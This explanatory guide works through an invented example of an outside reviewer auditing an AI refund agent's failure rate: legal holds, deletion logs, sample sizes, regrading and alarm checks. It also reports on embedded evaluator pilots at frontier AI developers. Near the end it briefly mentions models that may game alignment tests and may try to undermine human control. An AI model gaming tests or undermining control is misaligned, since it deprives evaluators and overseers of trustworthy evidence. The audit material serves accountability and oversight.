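A legal hold suspends deletion of records that a lawsuit or investigation may need. A company should start one when it has good reason to expect a dispute, even if no one has filed a claim yet. In US federal courts, a company that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence can face sanctions, and the most severe ones apply if it meant to deprive the other side of the evidence.

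If the customer in run 88214 threatens to sue in the eleventh month, the shop should copy that trace, its grade, the refund policy and the relevant entry in the linking table to a store with no automatic deletion. If the customer claims that the agent treats a whole group unfairly, the shop has to preserve other customers' cases too. It should also immediately ask the model vendor and payment provider to keep their copies, which they may otherwise delete on their own schedules.

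A mistaken deletion can't be reversed once the key is destroyed, so the deletion program should check the list of holds, then wait two weeks before destroying any keys. Each hold needs an owner, a stated scope and a review date. Otherwise the shop could store personal data indefinitely for a dispute that ended years ago.

Authorities can also order operators to preserve records. Under the amended AI Act, the AI Office can require the operators it supervises to retain all data and documents it considers necessary to assess compliance. It mainly supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. An operator that builds an agent on an unrelated vendor's model would usually answer to national authorities instead.

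Like complaints, the traces that remain under a hold are not a random sample, so the shop should not use them to estimate a failure rate.

### Showing what the shop deleted

A company can show that it followed a deletion schedule written in advance and that the deleted records match the schedule, although it can't prove that it destroyed every copy of a file. Without that evidence, a reviewer can't distinguish routine deletion from an attempt to hide bad runs.

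For each deletion, the shop should log the run numbers, the rule that applied, the date, the result of the check for holds, and the person or program responsible. The log should not repeat any of the deleted content. For the first baseline week, the entry could contain these figures:

| Runs from 2 to 8 March 2026 (invented) | Number |
|---|---|
| Deleted in March 2027 | 3,597 |
| Kept as graded sample | 400 |
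| Kept under legal hold, none of them graded | 3 |
| Total | 4,000 |

The total has to match the sealed list of closed cases. If the log accounted for only 3,990 runs, the shop would have to explain the other ten. If the shop had deleted some runs in June 2026, nine months early, the reviewer should ask what happened that month. The shop can include the deletion log in its daily digest to the reviewer.

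The reviewer can also pick ten deleted runs and ask the shop to try to recover them from its main storage, its backups and the monitoring tool. If the shop finds a readable copy, it has failed to delete personal data on time. Finding none is only limited evidence that no copies remain, because an employee may have an export on a laptop.

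## What an outside reviewer checks

In October 2026, the refund shop gives its reviewer a file for the third quarter. The file opens with this claim, invented for this example: "Between 29 June and 27 September 2026, refund agent 2.3 broke refund policy 3 in at most 5% of cases, and its failure rate was no more than 1 point above baseline record 1." The reviewer checks the file in a fixed order, because a fault at an early step can make the later steps pointless.

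| Step | What the file must contain |
|---|---|
| 1. Claim and scope | Dates, agent version, policy version, channels covered, exclusions |
| 2. Measure | Dated failure definition, grading instructions, error rates of any judge model |
| 3. Baseline | Signed record with its digest and timestamp, and the graded cases behind it |
| 4. Completeness | List of closed cases, run numbers, end markers, payment ledger |
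| 5. Integrity | Hash chain, public keys, deletion log |
| 6. Headline rate | Random seeds, selection chances, every grade entry, analysis code and package versions |
| 7. Grades | Traces of all graded cases, and the policy text in force |
| 8. Alarms | Test plan, weekly counts, every alarm, follow-up samples, change log |

The reviewer should already have the daily digests, the filed test plans and the random seeds, and should get the ledger directly from the payment provider. For a cover sheet, the shop could adapt the "Auditability Card", a short standard summary of how auditable an agent system is, which Nian and colleagues propose.

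### From the claim to the records

The reviewer first compares the claim with the data behind it. The shop's failure definition covers requests by web chat and e-mail. If the agent also started answering phone calls in August, the claim must explicitly exclude those calls. The reviewer then checks that the definition was written before the first baseline grade was given and that it counts the errors that matter to the people who will rely on the claim.

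For the baseline, the reviewer checks the signed record's digest against the one received in May and recounts the 128 failures in 3,200 cases. The reviewer then matches the case list to the ledger and run numbers, and checks the hash chain against the daily digests. If cases are missing or a digest doesn't match, the reviewer works out how many cases the problem could affect before going further.

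### Testing 59 records

Software can check all 52,000 of the quarter's records for missing fields. Other checks need a person, such as comparing the customer's message in the trace with the original in the chat system, or comparing the logged approval with what the employee saw. The reviewer does these checks on a random sample and counts any mismatch as an exception.

A reviewer who samples 59 records and finds none defective can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the records are defective. If 5% were defective, the chance of drawing 59 sound records in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 58 records the chance would be 5.1%, just above the 5% limit. The total number of records hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

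A single exception defeats the statement.

| Exceptions in 59 records | Upper limit on the defective share, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0% |
| One | 7.8% |
| Two | 10.3% |

If 5% of the records were defective, a random sample of 59 would still contain at most one defective record about 20% of the time, so that result is weak evidence that the defect rate is below 5%.

A reviewer who wants to allow one exception has to draw 93 records from the start. Drawing 59, finding an exception and then adding 34 more raises the risk of wrongly accepting records that are 5% defective to about 7.5%, because the records can pass at either stage. To keep that risk below 5%, the reviewer would need to add 90 records instead of 34 and find no exceptions among them.

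The smaller sample is also more likely to fail good records. If only 1% of records were defective, a sample of 59 would include at least one exception 45% of the time, while the 93-record plan would fail 24% of the time. The reviewer should choose the plan before drawing the sample and investigate every exception, however many there are, because one wrong approval amount may be a typing error or may come from a software fault that affects every large refund.

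Even if the sample has no exceptions, the quarter could still contain almost 2,600 defective records. The sample also doesn't measure the agent's performance, because an accurate record of a wrong decision is not an exception. At a 4% failure rate, the 59 records would contain two or three wrong decisions on average.

### Recomputing the rate and regrading cases

To recalculate the headline rate, the reviewer repeats each weekly draw from the sealed case lists, matches the selected cases to their grades and counts the failures. The reviewer should run the shop's code and also write a short separate program, because rerunning the shop's code alone would repeat any mistake in it.

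Suppose the shop reports 208 failures in 5,200 cases, or 4.0%, but the reviewer counts 211. Three cases have two recorded grades, first "failed" and later "correct". The shop counted the later grades and the reviewer counted the first ones. The difference is tiny, but the reviewer should read the three cases and check that the grading instructions specify which grade counts.

To find failures that the original graders missed, the reviewer has independent graders re-mark cases without seeing the original marks or dates. Recomputing the rate cannot reveal these failures. The reviewer draws 800 cases that the shop marked correct, 400 from the quarter and 400 from the baseline, and adds some known failures so that the new graders can't assume every case passed. The new graders also need a third mark, "undecidable", for cases where the record lacks a fact that the policy depends on.

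Suppose they find two missed failures in each group of 400. That has different consequences for the two parts of the claim.

- **At most 5%.** If the shop missed failures in 0.5% of the cases it passed, the quarter's true failure rate was about 4.5%. But two misses in 400 are compatible with a miss rate of up to 1.6%, which would put the failure rate at about 5.5%. This part is unproven. If misses continued at the same rate, the reviewer would have to regrade about 1,800 cases to settle it.
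- **No more than 1 point above the baseline.** The equal number of misses gives no sign that grading became more lenient. The samples are too small to exclude a modest change, so the conclusion has to state that it assumes equal strictness.

A sample of 59 would be far too small for this step. Even if it contained no missed failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 9%.

### The alarm history

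The shop's weekly failure counts for the quarter were 15, 13, 17, 14, 16, 12, 27, 24, 20, 12, 14, 11 and 13. The reviewer recalculates the cumulative sum, which grows by each week's failures above 20. It reaches 7 in the seventh week and 11 in the eighth, the week of 17 August. The alarm limit is 10, so the file must contain an alarm for that week. If it doesn't, the shop either skipped the test or left out the result.

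In this example, the file contains the alarm. Staff found that the order database had started returning the wrong date, and they repaired it on 28 August. They also graded another 1,200 cases, as the test plan required, and found 66 failures (5.5%), which is enough to confirm a rise over the baseline.

The reviewer compares these dates with the change log, checks that nobody altered the alarm limit, and asks whether the shop paid the customers it had wrongly refused. The alarm also affects the conclusion, because the quarter's average of 4.0% includes two weeks in which 6.4% of graded cases failed.

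### Controls and performance

A control is a step meant to prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that an employee must approve refunds above $200. The reviewer can test this rule by checking that every refund above $200 paid in the quarter had an earlier approval for the same order and amount. If so, the control operated throughout the quarter, but the agent may still have handled large refunds badly. In the baseline, about 13% of large refunds broke the policy even though software found none paid without approval.

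An agent can also perform well while a control is not working. Suppose an update switches off the payment block for a week, but the agent still asks for approval every time.

A screenshot of the block's setting proves only that the block was active on the day of the screenshot. To test a whole quarter, the reviewer needs evidence from every part of it, such as log entries for blocked payments. The weekly grading is also a control. It should have run 13 times in the quarter, so the reviewer can check every run instead of a sample.

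### Two ways to word the conclusion

The evidence supports this statement: "Graders found 208 policy breaches in 5,200 randomly selected refund cases closed between 29 June and 27 September 2026 (4.0%). We recomputed this figure from the records. If grading was equally strict in both periods, the average failure rate for the quarter was no more than 1 percentage point above the rate in baseline record 1, at 95% confidence. A database fault raised the rate to about 6% for part of August. Regrading found missed failures, so the evidence does not establish that the true rate was at most 5%."

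**Overstated:** "We audited the refund agent and confirm that it works as it did at approval, with more than 95% of decisions correct."

The second version omits the missed failures and the August fault. "Works" could cover speed, cost or politeness, which the reviewer never examined, and the present tense implies that the finding still holds after the last day in the records. The second version also names no agent version or baseline, so a reader could apply it to a later agent version that nobody has tested.

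Published assessments of AI companies contain similar limits. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's 15 July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four developers, gives exact dates for the assessment period and states whether companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

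### Outside access at frontier developers

Three recent arrangements give outsiders access to frontier developers, the companies that build these models. They do not cover ordinary operators such as the refund shop.

METR's proposal of 14 October 2026 aims to inform the public better about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Under the proposal, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact non-public information, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers still could not check that material.

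A day later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require certain sensitive findings to be redacted. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company cannot veto publication.

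OpenAI's embedded assessors come from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which the company named in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered the assessors credible but also thought the access fell short of Altman's promise.

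Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can examine a handful of models and selected alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with six people, in which Apollo may also publicly explain the limits of its work.

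These arrangements are voluntary. An Illinois law signed in July 2026, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). It is the first US state law to do so, and it does not apply to the refund shop either.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least quarterly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors verify or falsify developers' safety claims, much as auditors do in other industries. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies do not yet make structured claims that anyone can cleanly check, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. The refund shop's claim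 is much easier to test because it concerns a count of past decisions under a written policy.

### Objections to this kind of review

Operators may choose measures that favour them. If the refund shop counted only wrongful payments and ignored wrongful refusals, its failure rate in an ordinary week would be about 1.5% instead of 4.0%. A seal would not prevent this, because the shop could seal the narrow definition before the baseline. The reviewer can reject a measure that leaves out errors customers care about, or require the claim to be worded as "wrongful payments" instead of "failures". Customers or a regulator could also help write the definition. A reviewer who arrives after the baseline has less influence, so the shop should agree on the measure with the reviewer before the baseline starts.

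A good measure can still distort behaviour once managers have a target to meet. In the baseline, a quarter of the refund cases were disputed, and the agent failed on 10% of those and 2% of the rest. If the shop sent half the disputed cases to employees, the agent's failure rate would fall from 4.0% to 3.1% even though its decisions had not improved. Customers may benefit, but the shop should not present the lower rate as evidence of a better agent. Reporting the share of cases sent to employees would expose the change, and choosing the cases to grade by an unpredictable random draw prevents staff from taking extra care only with those cases. Neither safeguard protects qualities that nobody measures. Cotra raises a related problem with developers' alignment benchmarks, where it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game the tests.

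Reviewers also depend on their clients. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that frontier companies should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. Reviewers who charge no fee can still depend on a company in other ways. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot but needs the company's approval for its staff and any further access. METR acknowledges that companies it has worked with provided access and tokens.

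Re-performance gives some protection here, because a second reviewer with the same file should get the same failure rate, so a lenient reviewer risks being caught. It gives less protection when the conclusion depends on judgement. The refund shop's payment provider or insurer could choose and pay the reviewer instead, although each would have its own interests.

The workload is the hardest objection to answer for a small operator. Rao and colleagues list resource requirements among the challenges that affect every kind of monitoring. At an assumed five minutes per case, the refund shop spends about 33 hours a week on grading, and regrading 800 cases takes another 67 hours. A small shop can't spare those hours, but it can make a weaker claim. Grading 100 random cases a quarter would take about eight hours. If four of them failed, the shop could state, at 95% confidence, that its failure rate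 was below 9%. Software could still check every large payment for an approval with little extra work. The small shop would miss modest drift, and a limit of 9% would not justify leaving decisions to the agent if a wrong one could seriously harm somebody.
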